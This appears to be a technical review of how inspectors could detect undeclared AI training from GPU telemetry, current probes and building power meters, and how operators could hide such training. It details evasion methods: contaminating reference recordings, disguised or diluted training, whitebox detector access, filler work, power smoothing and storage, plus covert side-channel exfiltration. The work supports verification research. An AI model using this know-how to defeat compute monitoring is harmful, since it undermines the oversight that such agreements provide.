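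The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including windows from five kinds of disguised training it had not seen before. On a separate test day, it wrongly flagged 0.6% of decode windows and 0.1% of idle ones. Kimpson also ran it as a continuous monitor that raised an alarm when three of five successive windows looked wrong. The test day included 188 usable episodes of training hidden in declared inference, lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes. The monitor detected all of them, with a median delay of 3 seconds, though Kimpson counted 47 as detected because an alarm was already active when they began.

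The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours. It spent less than half an hour on decode, and the monitor raised no alarms in that time. With so little data, the true rate during decode could be as high as 6.3 alarms an hour. The test day included no prefill.

An alarm from this detector means that the chip did something undeclared, which may or may not have been training. When the GPU ran undeclared scientific calculations, the detector was in alarm 99.8% of the time. That is the right response under an agreement that requires operators to declare everything, but declaring everything could be a heavy burden for an operator that serves many models and changes them often. Kimpson did not test how many recordings such an operator would need.

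### When the reference recordings are wrong

The detector uses one set of reference recordings to model declared work and another to set its alarm threshold. Kimpson introduced faults into both sets and found that some were obvious and others almost undetectable.

If inspectors leave out a declared workload entirely, the mistake is easy to notice. A detector with only decode in both sets was in alarm for 99.97% of the time that the chip was idle. Idling was permitted, so the detector was useless, but the near-constant alarms would have alerted inspectors to the omission.

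A workload that is in the threshold set but missing from the set used to fit the detector is more dangerous. Kimpson fitted the detector to decode only, then set the threshold using both decode and idle. Idle got high scores because it was unlike decode, and this pushed the threshold above the scores of hidden training. The monitor missed all 188 episodes but raised no alarms on declared work, so it appeared to be working perfectly.

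An operator could cause a similar failure by secretly training while inspectors make the threshold recordings. The threshold is the score that 95% of those recordings stay below, so it rises sharply once training makes up more than 5% of them. Kimpson added 18 windows of training (90 seconds) to 340 clean windows, which made training 5.03% of about half an hour of recordings. The detector then missed every window of one disguised run, in which training and inference shared the GPU without restrictions.

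If the other set contains training, the detector learns to treat training as normal. When training made up 7% of that set, the detector no longer flagged a full training run, though it still caught LoRA fine-tuning. Neither kind of contamination caused extra alarms on declared work.

The inspectorate can test for silent failures with a positive control, a known training run that the monitor should flag. A small run would be enough, so the test can stay within the agreement's limits. The working monitor flagged every window of ordinary training, while the one with the idle recordings in the wrong place flagged only 0.17%, so a single control run would have exposed the fault. But the detector contaminated with 18 training windows still flagged more than 99% of ordinary training while missing the disguised run, so the controls should include disguised training that closely resembles the declared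 work.

The inspectorate also needs to witness the reference recordings. Scher and Thiergart warn that inspectors may struggle to confirm that the code they are shown is the code that is running. Repeating part of the job on trusted hardware can confirm the job's results, but does not rule out a second program running alongside it. Inspectors might therefore insist on restarting the machine with software they have examined. Kimpson compares the problem to verifying nuclear warheads, where inspectors must establish that a template is genuine before comparing each warhead with it.

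One visit is probably not enough to record a reliable reference. In a smaller test, a reference made from about four minutes of decode flagged 29% of decode windows recorded on other days, compared with 11% of the remaining windows from its own recording. The full reference, which covered several days, was much more stable.

### Why the accuracies cannot be ranked

| | Rahman and Tajdari | Gargiulo and Kulp | Kimpson |
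|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | Nine NVML readings, once a second | Supply current, 10 million samples a second | Supply current, 200,000 samples a second |
| Hardware | Nine GPU models, up to eight GPUs at once | One H200 | One H200 |
| Data | 1,404 runs, about 117 GPU-hours | 930 genuine and 680 disguised traces of 5 seconds | 23.4 hours in 62 runs |
| Detector learns from | Training, inference and other work | Training, inference and non-AI work | Declared work only |
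| Main result | 98.2% of windows correct | 97% of traces correct | At least 99.9% of training windows flagged |
| False alarms | 3.06% of windows without training | Included in the 3% of traces in the wrong class | One in 8.8 hours, mostly idle |
| Hardest disguise | 43% detected | 48–88% detected, at least 98% with an added rule | All 188 hidden episodes detected, but no diluted LoRA |
| If the operator controls all software | Needs protected hardware to prevent false readings | Needs a protected probe | Needs a protected probe and witnessed recordings |

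Kimpson's figures look best, but they come from the narrowest test, which used one small model on one chip and left out the disguise that caused the most trouble in the other two studies. The percentages also measure different things. An accuracy of 97% accounts for both missed training and false alarms, while a detection rate of 99.9% doesn't account for false alarms. Gargiulo and Kulp mistakenly quote 98.2% as the telemetry classifier's average on strategies it had never seen, but that average was 92.2%. The higher figure comes from the whole collection, in which the classifier had already seen examples of the disguises.

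Kimpson tried to compare the methods on equal terms by rebuilding Gargiulo and Kulp's classifiers from their published recordings. The rebuilt classifiers were 91% accurate on the original data, compared with 97% for the originals. On Kimpson's recordings, a classifier fitted only to ordinary work missed the run in which training and inference shared the GPU without restrictions. One also fitted to disguised training caught this run but labeled every window of declared prefill as training. An inspectorate could not have predicted either failure from the classifiers' results on the original data.

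Kimpson also trained a conventional classifier on labeled examples of training and other work from the monitored GPU itself. It caught every shared run and all 188 hidden episodes, but raised three false alarms in less than half an hour of decode. Much of the advantage of Kimpson's detector may therefore come from recording on the same chip, and less from learning only declared work.

A shared set of test recordings would make such comparisons easier. *open telemetry as a first metrological layer for technical*, a proposal on the forum LessWrong, suggests that publicly funded computing centers publish labeled telemetry from real AI runs. One candidate is Alps, a Swiss cluster with more than 10,000 GH200s. Its telemetry would cover realistic work at a larger scale than any of these studies reached. But volunteers would have no reason to disguise their work, so researchers would still have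 to produce disguised runs themselves.

### An operator that knows the detector

In the last round of their contest, Rahman and Tajdari gave the attacker full access to the previous classifier, so the attacker could look for blind spots and run a copy to check whether the disguise was working. Evasion reached 94% at its highest. Retraining the classifier on some of the new strategies raised detection of the strategies left out of retraining to 43% for LoRA and 87% for full training. Rahman and Tajdari call such access a "disaster scenario for governance", comparable to a developer infiltrating the regulator and stealing the classifier.

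*whitebox evasion is the baseline for gpu workload*, another LessWrong post, argues that inspectorates should expect whitebox evasion. States that distrust each other will not accept a classifier they cannot examine, so the agreement would require giving it to the operator. Designers of nuclear safeguards equipment make a similar assumption about their adversary. The argument is convincing for a treaty between rival states, so the relevant results from the telemetry study in that case are the 43% and 87%, not the 98.2%. Keeping the classifier secret is more realistic for a cloud company monitoring its customers.

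Neither probe study tested an operator that adjusts its disguise to the detector. Kimpson's detector has a narrow margin. The window of hidden training closest to the threshold scored 0.658, while the threshold was 0.629 and could plausibly have been 0.641 with different calibration recordings. An operator with its own copy of the detector could try many disguises and use whichever scored lowest.

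The post suggests publishing the algorithm but keeping secret which moments the inspectorate will examine. This would prevent some attacks, such as one of Rahman and Tajdari's that relied on knowing when the classifier's time windows began and ended. The inspectorate could choose those times at random. But a secret schedule would not help against work disguised to look permitted at every moment.

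Combining many windows could help more. Suppose the classifier detects 43% of windows of disguised training, wrongly flags 3.06% of other windows, and makes its errors independently. An alarm raised when at least three of ten windows are flagged would then catch the training 88% of the time and be false only 0.3% of the time when there is no training. But the errors are unlikely to be independent, because a training run repeats the same steps thousands of times, and a disguise that works in one window may keep working in later ones.

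Rahman and Tajdari expect evasion to be uneconomic for the largest training runs. The post replies that cost deters companies but not governments or others who are willing to pay and wait. The delay grows with the size of the run. For the imaginary data center, a 69% loss of throughput adds less than three days to a run of 10²⁴ FLOP. It extends a run of 10²⁶ FLOP from four months to more than a year, which is a serious delay in a fast-moving field and gives the inspectorate much longer to notice.

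Using several kinds of sensor would make a disguise harder to design, because even an operator that knew the detector perfectly would have to make the current, heat and sound all match the same permitted job. One of the telemetry study's researchers plans tests with independent sensors, including a current probe, a thermal camera, microphones and magnetic sensors, according to *adversarially robust workload classification using hardware sensors*, a page on the research-funding site Manifund.

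### Alarms from 10,000 chips

One false alarm in 8.8 hours is tolerable for a single chip. If the same rate applied to each of the 10,000 accelerators in the imaginary data center, the inspectorate would receive

10,000 / 8.8 ≈ 1,100 alarms an hour,

or about 19 a minute. If each took an inspector ten minutes to resolve, about 190 inspectors would have to be on duty at all times. The true number could be much higher or lower, because the rate comes from a single alarm on a mostly idle chip. At the upper limit for decode, 6.3 an hour, there would be 63,000 alarms an hour.

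The telemetry classifier would have a similar problem. With a false-positive rate of 3.06%, it would wrongly flag about 300 of the 10,000 chips at any moment. If training were rare, most of its flags would be false. For example, if 100 of 10,000 windows contained training, the classifier would flag about 99 of them and 303 of the other 9,900, so only about one flag in four would be correct. In Rahman and Tajdari's data, 97% of flags were correct, but training made up 62% of the runs.

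An inspectorate can reduce the workload by looking for groups of alarms. A hidden job that started on 1,000 chips would cause about 1,000 alarms almost at once, against a normal background of 19 a minute. A job on 16 chips would be much harder to notice, because it would raise the count to about 35 in one minute, which also happens by chance about once a day. The operator could also avoid causing a group of alarms by starting the chips one at a time. False alarms can come in groups too, for example if a software update changes the power pattern of every chip in a hall.

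The inspectorate could also monitor only some of the chips. With probes on 100 chips chosen at random, it would expect about 11 false alarms an hour. If a hidden job used 1,000 of the 10,000 chips, at least one of those chips would almost certainly have a probe. If the job used 16, the chance would be only about 15%. The operator must not know which chips have probes, or it could train on the others. To hide the probes, the inspectorate might fit identical but empty enclosures to some of the other chips. A meter further up the power supply would avoid the need to choose which chips to monitor, and Kimpson and colleagues have simulated detecting training from a whole building's power.

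Most alarms should not lead directly to an inspection. Baker and colleagues suggest a series of increasingly burdensome responses to ambiguous evidence, starting with a request for clarification. The inspectorate could then conduct a focused investigation, demand more intrusive checks on particular machines, or ask the operator to pause a cluster. For a single chip, a program could send the request automatically and compare the answer with the maintenance log. If hundreds of chips triggered alarms together and the operator had no explanation, inspectors could ask to rerun the declared work from those hours.

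## Detecting training from a building's power meter

A single meter on a building's supply could replace thousands of probes on individual cables. It would miss details such as the short dip during an optimizer update, but it can detect thousands of chips raising and lowering their power together. Kimpson and colleagues tested this approach in simulation. Whether it would work in a real data center depends partly on equipment that operators are installing to protect the electricity grid.

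### Why the power rises and falls together

Chips that train a model together wait for one another at every step, so their power draw rises and falls in unison. An accelerator can draw close to its rated maximum while computing and close to its idle power while communicating, according to *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA.

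In the model that Kimpson and colleagues use, this cycle repeats between 0.5 and 1.5 times a second. The chips compute for 55–80% of each cycle, and their power drops by about 30% for the rest. If all 10,000 accelerators in the imaginary data center took part, the site's load would fall by about 2.1 MW and recover roughly once a second.

Chips that work independently produce a much smaller effect. If each of 10,000 chips varied by 210 W at random times, most of the changes would cancel, and the total would vary by around 210 W × √10,000, or 21 kilowatts. The cycle is also easier to detect in a large cluster than on one chip, because a single chip has no others to wait for. On a single A100, the power varied by only a few watts around 370 W.

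The length of the cycle also changes during a run. Each step finishes only when the slowest chip does, so one overheated GPU or congested network link slows the whole job. These slowdowns last from tens of seconds to hours and sometimes reach tens of percent. Daily temperature changes shift the speed by another 1–2%.

### Following a drifting frequency

A steady cycle would produce a sharp peak at one frequency, which a standard test could find. When the cycle drifts, the peak spreads over many frequencies and the test fails. Kimpson and colleagues therefore use Viterbi tracking, a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research that follows a frequency as it changes.

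The program divides a five-minute recording into 36 overlapping segments of 16 seconds. In each segment, it measures the strength of the power variation at 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 hertz (Hz, or cycles per second). It divides each strength by the segment's median strength and takes the natural logarithm, which gives the contrast. A contrast of 0 means the strength equals the median, and a contrast of 3 means it is about 20 times the median.

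The program then looks for the best path through the segments, choosing one frequency in each. Large jumps in frequency are unlikely in a real training run, so a path loses one point for every step to a neighboring frequency:

V = (sum of contrasts − number of frequency steps) / number of segments.

Suppose three successive segments have these contrasts:

| Frequency | Segment 1 | Segment 2 | Segment 3 |
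|---|---|---|---|
| 0.88 Hz | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| 0.94 Hz | 0.5 | 2.8 | 0.6 |
| 1.00 Hz | 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.9 |

A path that stays at 0.88 Hz collects 4.2 points. A path that moves up one frequency each time collects 8.7 and loses 2, which leaves 6.7, the highest total of any path. Its score V is 6.7/3, or about 2.2.

The program avoids trying all of the roughly 10⁴⁹ possible paths through a full recording by keeping only the best path to each frequency in each segment. In the example, the best path to 0.94 Hz in segment 2 starts at 0.88 Hz and scores 3.0 − 1 + 2.8 = 4.8 points. Extending it to 1.00 Hz in segment 3 subtracts one point and adds 2.9, for a total of 6.7.

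Inference also produces strong frequencies, but they change at random between segments. A jump from 0.5 to 1.0 Hz loses eight points, usually more than it gains. In one simulated example, inference scored 0.73, below the alarm threshold of about 0.91.

### Results without concealment

Kimpson and colleagues had no recordings from a real data center, so they simulated them with a published model of training power and their own model of inference power. In each simulated building, one large job used 90% of the AI power, and eight small training and fine-tuning jobs shared the rest. The tracker had to classify the large job as training or inference. The team set the threshold so that 1% of the inference recordings triggered false alarms.

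The tracker detected every training run when the cycle drifted by up to 0.4 Hz, and 96% of runs when it drifted by 1.5 Hz, the largest drift tested. The better of two conventional fixed-frequency tests detected 98% of runs without drift but only 23% with a drift of 0.4 Hz.

The meter needs to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. A one-second average covers a complete cycle at 1 Hz, so the high and low parts cancel, and detection falls to 32%. The H100's default power reading is therefore too slow, because it averages over one second. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta data center where the usual rack readings are also too slow, because the power supplies average over one second and the logs keep a value only every few seconds. An inspectorate would need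 a faster meter even if it trusted these readings, but ordinary meters that take ten readings a second would be fast enough.

### What it costs to hide the cycle

Kimpson and colleagues then simulated eight evasion strategies. Four disturbed the timing or the amount of work in each step, and the others moved the cycle to a different frequency, softened its transitions, filled in the low-power periods or mixed the run with other jobs. The tracker detected at least 95% of runs in 43 of the 46 combinations of strategy and strength.

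Irregular pauses hid at most 24% of five-minute windows, and at that setting training took 2.6 times as long. Varying the amount of work between updates was more effective, and its strongest form hid 73% of windows without slowing the chips.

However, this strategy makes learning less efficient, because the progress from each update grows more slowly than the batch size. A standard approximation for that progress, as a fraction of the maximum, is B/(B + N), where B is the batch size and N depends on how much the training examples disagree about the best change to the weights. In the team's test, N was about 14 units and the normal batch was 8. An update on 64 units therefore makes 64/78 of the maximum progress, compared with 8/22 for a normal one, which is about 2.3 times the progress for eight times the work.

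To measure how much extra computation the strategy requires in total, the team trained a language model with 30 million weights on 400 million tokens. The version that hid 73% of windows needed 93% more computation to reach the same prediction error, or 81% more after the team adjusted the training settings to suit it. Another version hid 55% of windows and needed 267% more. If these percentages also applied to large models, a result that normally takes the imaginary data center 28 hours would take 54 to 103 hours. Nobody has tested whether they do, and a skilled operator might find a variation that needs less computation.

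Long runs give the inspectorate many chances to detect them, but it can't treat every suspicious window as a violation. A day contains 288 five-minute windows, so a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about three false alarms a day at an honest site. Kimpson and colleagues combine the windows instead. For each one, they estimate p, the share of inference windows with a score at least as high, and calculate

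e = 1/(2√p).

They multiply these values together over the day and raise an alarm when the product exceeds 1,000. A window with p = 0.01 multiplies the product by 5, and an unremarkable window with p = 0.64 multiplies it by 0.625. Five successive windows at p = 0.01 would trigger an alarm.

Against the strategy that hid 73% of windows, this test caught 44% of 200 simulated runs within an hour and 87% within a day. Most of the remaining runs would have escaped detection however long the test continued. The test raised a false alarm on only 3 of 2,000 days of honest operation.

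The 87% may overstate how often a well-informed operator would be detected. The strategy worked best at certain cycle speeds, and the simulation chose the speeds at random. An operator that knew which speeds were hardest to detect could try to design its run to use them.

### How realistic is the simulation?

The model of training power is based on published measurements. Its developers could compare it with real data centers only in general terms, because facility-scale recordings are proprietary. Kimpson and colleagues have not checked their inference model against any recordings. If real inference is more regular than they assumed, the tracker will raise more false alarms.

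Real training may also have a slower cycle than the tracker's search range covers, which extends to cycles of about 3.3 seconds. Parshall studied power logs from three real training jobs on 8 or 16 H100s, and their cycles took 10 to 16 seconds. Choukse and colleagues describe cycles of about a second to tens of seconds, depending on job size. An inspectorate could search for slower cycles by analyzing longer segments, but would then need longer recordings to follow the drift.

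Parshall also shows why an inspectorate cannot rely on a theoretical false-alarm rate. A standard formula predicted 0.12 false alarms in 120 hours of readings from a laboratory's power supply, but between 37 and 110 of those hours had a false alarm, because the formula assumes that background activity stays the same from hour to hour. Thresholds learned from each site's earlier readings worked much better, though the false-alarm rate was still sometimes 7 to 13 times the intended rate when the background changed. A data center's background will differ from the laboratory's, but its equipment and customers also change.

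An alarm does not prove that anyone is training a model. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five other loads with a regular cycle, including periodic inference requests and a power controller. Classifiers that combined the tracker's score with other measurements labeled at least 97% of these recordings as training. The team also found a regular cycle on a real A100, where power management produced a cycle of two to three seconds whenever the load varied. An inspectorate could list each site's known cycles, but an operator that knew the list could try to match its training to one of them.

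The team also did not test whether the tracker can detect runs that use less than 20% of the AI power. It detected every run in the mixing test, where the main job's share went down to 20%. In the imaginary data center, 500 accelerators are 5% of the total, but they could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 23 days. They would be 20% of one hall, so it would be better to put meters on the hall feeds than one on the site supply.

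The detection method also depends on chips working in step. Choukse and colleagues note that asynchronous training, in which chips do not wait for one another, avoids the power swings but can make the model less accurate or slower to learn. Another training method, DiLoCo, divides the chips into "islands" that each train a copy of the model and exchange results only occasionally. Each island still has its own power cycle. If the imaginary data center used 20 islands of 500 chips, the site's power would contain 20 cycles of about 105 kW at slightly different speeds, instead of a single 2.1 MW cycle. Kimpson and colleagues did not test this arrangement.

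### Smoothing the load to protect the grid

Electricity companies want operators to reduce the same power swings that the inspectorate wants to detect. Swings at certain frequencies can make the shafts of power-station turbines vibrate and eventually break. Choukse and colleagues give an example of a utility rule that limits fluctuations between 0.1 and 20 Hz, a band that covers the tracker's whole search range. An operator could therefore have a legitimate reason to remove most of the evidence of training.

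One way to smooth out the power pulses from training is to run useless calculations, or filler work, whenever the chips would otherwise be waiting. Meta used a program that does this on a training cluster at a site with about 83,000 GB200 accelerators. Ardestani and colleagues report that it slowed applications by less than 3% and "completely mitigated" the pulses. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* describes a program that starts and stops filler work within about five milliseconds.

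Training may still be detectable when the operator runs filler work, because power drops briefly before the filler starts. For a ten-second cycle, Parshall calculates that 31% of the signal at the main frequency remains if the filler takes a second to react, and 0.8% if it takes 25 milliseconds. More of the signal remains when cycles are faster. Kimpson and colleagues' tracker detected every simulated run in which the operator filled in the low-power periods, but they have not tried it on a cluster like Meta's.

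An inspectorate could require the operator to switch off the filler for five minutes at random times. This should be easy, since Meta's engineers control their filler with a single software setting. Testing one hall at a time would limit the swings in the imaginary data center to about 525 kilowatts. The operator might pause training as soon as the filler stopped, so inspectors would also need to look for a sudden drop in load or a switch to other work.

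Filler could hide undeclared computation. Choukse and colleagues mention that filler could be a useful low-priority job, although saving and restoring that job would cause delays. The inspectorate should therefore treat filler as declared work and examine its program.

Newer chips can smooth their own power draw. NVIDIA lets operators of GB200s set a minimum power level, limit how quickly power changes, and delay the drop when work stops. According to Parshall, the minimum can be at most 90% of rated power, so a job that peaks at the rated level would still vary by about 10%. If the accelerators in the imaginary data center had this feature, the swing would shrink from 2.1 MW to 0.7 MW. Nobody has measured whether the tracker would detect the smaller swing.

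Oracle says these built-in features last only one to two years, depending on use, which may discourage operators from running them continuously. An agreement could set a lower limit on the power floor if the grid can tolerate it. To check the setting remotely, the inspectorate would need a signed report from the chip and would have to trust the chipmaker.

Energy storage can flatten the load without changing the chips' work. A battery or capacitor charges while the chips wait and discharges while they compute. The rack battery system in *EasyRider* spreads a change that takes milliseconds over thirty seconds or more. *Active Filter Design for Buffering Datacenter-Scale Power Fluctuations from Training AI* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that buffers up to 10 kW with $3,500 of parts. At that price, the parts to buffer 2.1 MW would cost about $735,000, compared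 with $300 million for the imaginary data center's chips.

A once-a-second cycle charges and discharges the store 86,400 times a day. Supercapacitors tolerate such frequent use with little wear, according to *Grid Integration of AI Data Centers* (2026), a review of storage methods. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), another review, describes rack-level storage as technically mature and says capacitor shelves can smooth changes that last milliseconds to seconds, a range that includes the cycles in Kimpson and colleagues' simulation.

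The inspectorate can respond by putting its meter between the storage and the chips, where the swings remain. Kimpson and colleagues also suggest metering the storage itself, because it must charge and discharge in time with the training. This requires only a few extra meters if one battery bank serves a hall, but if the storage is inside the racks, the inspectorate has to install meters inside the imaginary data center's 313 racks.

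An agreement could require operators to use central storage to keep metering simple. This would make the storage less effective, because the equipment between central batteries and the racks affects how the batteries respond, as *From Grid to Chip* (2026) explains. Storage near the racks absorbs the sharpest changes in power before they reach the power supplies and cables. For a site that already has rack storage, metering a random sample of racks may be a better compromise than replacing that storage.

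### Finding undeclared sites from the grid

A building meter helps only at sites the inspectorate already knows about. Koopmanschap and Barten expect satellites to reliably find data centers above about 10 MW, but perhaps not smaller ones. Parshall examines whether electricity records could reveal much smaller clusters, down to the 16 H100s that the draft treaty would allow outside monitored facilities.

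With cooling, such a cluster uses as much power as 20 average American households, so it would stand out on a residential meter. It would also be unusual on its own commercial meter because it runs day and night. Parshall compares sites by their load factor, which is average power divided by peak power. A typical business has a load factor of about 0.5, while a cluster running constantly has a load factor close to 1. In a sample of 796 buildings that averaged more than 50 kilowatts, only six had a median monthly load factor above 0.9. Calculating the load factor requires only 15-minute or hourly readings, which most American commercial meters can already collect.

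A cluster behind the meter of a factory or other large customer is harder to find. Parshall assumes that the host must use at least five times as much power as the cluster to hide it, and estimates that about 235,000 American sites do. If m of these sites contain clusters and inspectors visit a random share f, the chance of missing every cluster is approximately

(1 − f)^m.

An operator would need about 130 clusters of 16 H100s to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in two years. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them, inspectors would have to visit 2.3% of the sites, or about 2,650 a year. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would need only 13 clusters, so inspectors would have to make about 24,000 visits a year for the same chance. The U.S. workplace safety agency makes about 30,000 inspections a year.

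The calculation is much less favorable at the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. Under the same assumptions, two clusters could complete such a run within two years, and inspectors would have to visit 78% of the sites, or about 91,000 a year. Tracing chip sales would probably be more practical.

These estimates assume that inspectors recognize every cluster they visit and that meter records reveal every cluster with a smaller host. Parshall tested a simple screen for a lasting rise in monthly energy use, and it missed 17–26% of the clusters with smaller hosts. Allowing for the missed clusters would roughly double the number of visits.

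Faster meters might narrow the search by detecting the training cycle. Parshall added the logged training jobs to real recordings from the Caltech campus network. The detector found a 16-chip cluster's cycle in every hour at a building's main supply when the cluster drew its power from one of the three supply conductors, but missed it in most of the tests when the cluster drew evenly from all three. A national system would also need far fewer false alarms, because one a day on each of the about 200,000 US feeder lines, which carry power from local substations, would add up to 6 million a month.

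Parshall assumes that nobody has falsified the grid's measurements, which is reasonable when a government is looking for violations by private companies. Under a treaty, the government itself might be hiding the clusters, so inspectors would need their own sealed meters at substations.

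## Limiting what the instruments reveal about the operator's work

An operator may have good reason to refuse an instrument that works, because readings detailed enough to identify training can also reveal secrets. These can include a model's architecture (the number, types and sizes of its layers), its weights, or how heavily customers use it. A rival that learns the architecture can build a close imitation and use it to search for inputs that fool the original.

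### What researchers have recovered

An inspectorate's probe could reveal an operator's secrets. In 2022, Maia, Xiao and colleagues placed a magnetic sensor where such a probe would go, at a GPU's power cable, and worked out the structure of the neural network the GPU was running (*Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*).

Xiao, Feng and colleagues (2026) later showed, in *Peering Inside the Black-Box*, that a GPU's radio emissions can reveal a network's design from across a room. They measured emissions from five consumer GPUs running 260 networks that their analysis program had not seen before. The program identified the layers with 97.6% accuracy and settings such as layer size with 94.0% accuracy. On the GPU they tested at several distances, accuracy for layers was about 87% at five meters and 42% at seven. A concrete wall reduced accuracy for settings from 88.4% to 85.7%.

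These figures may not apply to a data center. Xiao and colleagues did not test servers in which several GPUs share one model. When they trained the program on one generation of GPU and tested it on another, its average accuracy for layers was only 70.5%.

Weights are harder to recover. In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a tiny network, but they had to place a probe right next to the chip. They also measured an RTX 4090 from one meter away, through glass, while it ran a language model with a billion weights. These measurements clearly showed how many tokens the model generated. For three individual weights, the correct value ranked first, fifth and twelfth among 5,106 candidates, but this took two million recordings and assumed that the attacker already knew neighboring weights. They consider the long-range attack impractical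 for now and say metal shielding would prevent it.

Slow readings can also reveal a model's architecture if the observer has a list of likely models. In *Energon*, Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues (2025) read the power and temperature of an NVIDIA A40 seven times a second for two minutes at a time, using tools available to ordinary users. On average, their program correctly identified which of four language model families was running 89% of the time. Within the two families they tested further, it distinguished the models every time. But it was trained on recordings of the same eight models, so the results do not show that it could describe an unfamiliar one. NVIDIA responded that telemetry should be off in security-sensitive settings such as confidential computing, but an inspectorate would want it on.

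### What each instrument exposes

Rahman and Tajdari call their once-a-second telemetry "content-agnostic" because the counters do not read the model itself. However, Chaudhuri and colleagues could sometimes infer a model's number of layers from such readings, taken seven times a second. Sampling once a second would probably not prevent this, because the models differed in their average power draw and in how quickly they warmed the chip.

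Even if nobody can identify the model, telemetry from 10,000 chips shows how many chips each job uses, when jobs crash, how fast customer traffic is growing and how much capacity is idle. A competitor could use this information to guess when a new model will be ready.

A fast probe covers fewer chips but shows the phases within each training step. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier attacks that used physical side channels (unintended signals such as current or radio emissions) to recover model architectures, weights and users' text. The attacks on text targeted models that route each token to a few specialized parts, because the choice of parts partly reveals the words.

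A slow meter on the building reveals the least about the model, but it still shows the size and timing of large training runs and the length of the training cycle. Kimpson and colleagues say the cycle's length depends on the model's size, the batch size and how the chips divide the work. If the imaginary data center trained for 28 hours with a one-second cycle, anyone with the readings could work out that it had updated the weights about 100,000 times.

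| Instrument | What it shows directly | What an observer might infer | Main protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telemetry, once a second | Each chip's load, power and memory use | Schedules, spare capacity, a known model's family | Analyze it on site |
| Fast probe at the chip | Changes in current within each training step | Architecture, batch arrangement | Filter the signal and analyze it inside the sealed device |
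| Slow meter at the building | Total load and the training cycle | Size and timing of large runs | Release alarms and delayed totals only |

### Recording and releasing less

An inspectorate can start by recording no faster than its detector requires. The chip probe may not need megahertz recording. Gargiulo and Kulp found that frequencies above 20 kHz carried less than 1.5% of the signal's power in every phase of training and in inference, and that the phases were easiest to tell apart below 200 Hz. At two bytes a sample, recording 38,000 samples a second instead of 10 million cuts one probe's output from 1.7 terabytes a day to 6.6 gigabytes.

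A slow recorder can still capture fast signals, however, because without a filter a fast variation appears in the recording as a false slow one, an effect called aliasing. The sensor therefore needs a filter ahead of the recorder, preferably a simple circuit that the operator's engineers can test. Filtering slightly raises the minimum sampling rate for a building meter. The tracker that Kimpson and colleagues tested worked at two readings a second partly because it could use the aliased signals. With a sharp filter, it would need about 3.4 readings a second, which ordinary meters can provide.

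Filtering could also help an operator disguise training. The rule that Gargiulo and Kulp wrote to catch diluted LoRA uses frequencies to distinguish weight updates from idle moments. Idle moments show mostly high-frequency noise and a 500 kHz tone, and a 20 kHz filter would remove both. Their tests of lower sampling rates used only undisguised work, so someone should repeat the evasion tests with the filter in place before an agreement sets the limit.

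The sealed device can also analyze its own readings. A building meter that takes ten readings a second collects 3,000 in five minutes, and the device could reduce these to a single yes or no. One such answer every five minutes would total 288 bits a day, which also limits how much a dishonest inspectorate could smuggle out in the messages. The device should send its answer at fixed times even when nothing is wrong, because irregular timing could carry hidden information. Any calculation that combines evidence from a whole day would also have to be done inside the device.

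Alarms need to go out immediately, since the hypothetical data center could complete a banned training run in 28 hours. Energy totals can wait until the end of the month or longer, when they are less useful to a competitor. The agreement should also set a date for deleting the readings, including backups. If the device encrypts everything it stores, destroying every copy of the key is enough to make the readings unrecoverable.

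### Keeping evidence for a disputed alarm

The less data the device keeps, the harder it is to investigate an alarm. For example, the operator might blame an alarm on the chips' power management, which can itself produce a regular cycle. The original readings might show whether that explanation is right, but there is no way to tell if the device stored only a "yes" result.

Old readings also become more useful as detectors improve. Gargiulo and Kulp could develop their rule for diluted LoRA because they had complete recordings to study. Kimpson and colleagues tried a version of their tracker that adds up the evidence from all possible frequency paths instead of following only the best one. Against the strategy that hid training best, this version raised detection from 28% to 36% of five-minute windows. An inspectorate that kept its readings could apply such an improvement to earlier months.

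One compromise is for the operator to keep the raw data under seal, as in the scheme for hashing network traffic in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. Inspectors can later choose records to be checked in a special facility. They learn whether the records comply with the rules without seeing the contents.

A power meter could encrypt each five-minute recording, leave it on the operator's storage and send its hash to the inspectorate. Each side would hold half of the key, so neither could read the recordings alone. The operator should not see the readings early, because it could use them to better disguise its work.

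After an alarm, the operator could first explain. If the explanation was inadequate, both sides would release their key halves for the hours in question and analyze the recordings on a computer that both had inspected. Only the agreed result would leave the room. The operator could not substitute a different recording, because the hash would not match. It could still delete the recording or withhold its half of the key, so the agreement would have to treat either as a violation.

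The inspectorate could use the same procedure to check that the device calculates its alarms correctly. If a share p of the results is wrong, reopening k randomly chosen recordings finds at least one error with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k.

The 11 meters on the imaginary data center's site and hall feeds would make about 95,000 recordings a month. If the device mishandled 1% of them, reopening 300 would reveal the problem about 95% of the time and expose 0.3% of the month's data.

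This compromise has drawbacks. Thieves could target the recordings for as long as they exist, and both sides must trust the computer that opens them. Building-level meters need very little storage, but fast probes need a lot. At 10 million samples a second, 100 probes would fill about 15,000 terabytes in 90 days, compared with about 60 terabytes at the lower rate.

### Information leaving a closed facility

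An inspectorate may also worry about information that the operator sends out. If inspectors monitor every network cable, an operator that has done undeclared work needs another way to get the results out, perhaps through the power lines or the machines' own emissions.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, surveyed these routes in *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026). The paper cites an experiment in which software sent about 1,000 bits a second through a power line by varying a processor's load. In another, radio emissions from ordinary memory chips carried 100,000 bits a second through 15 centimeters of concrete. Hidden transmitters could send more, but inspectors might find them.

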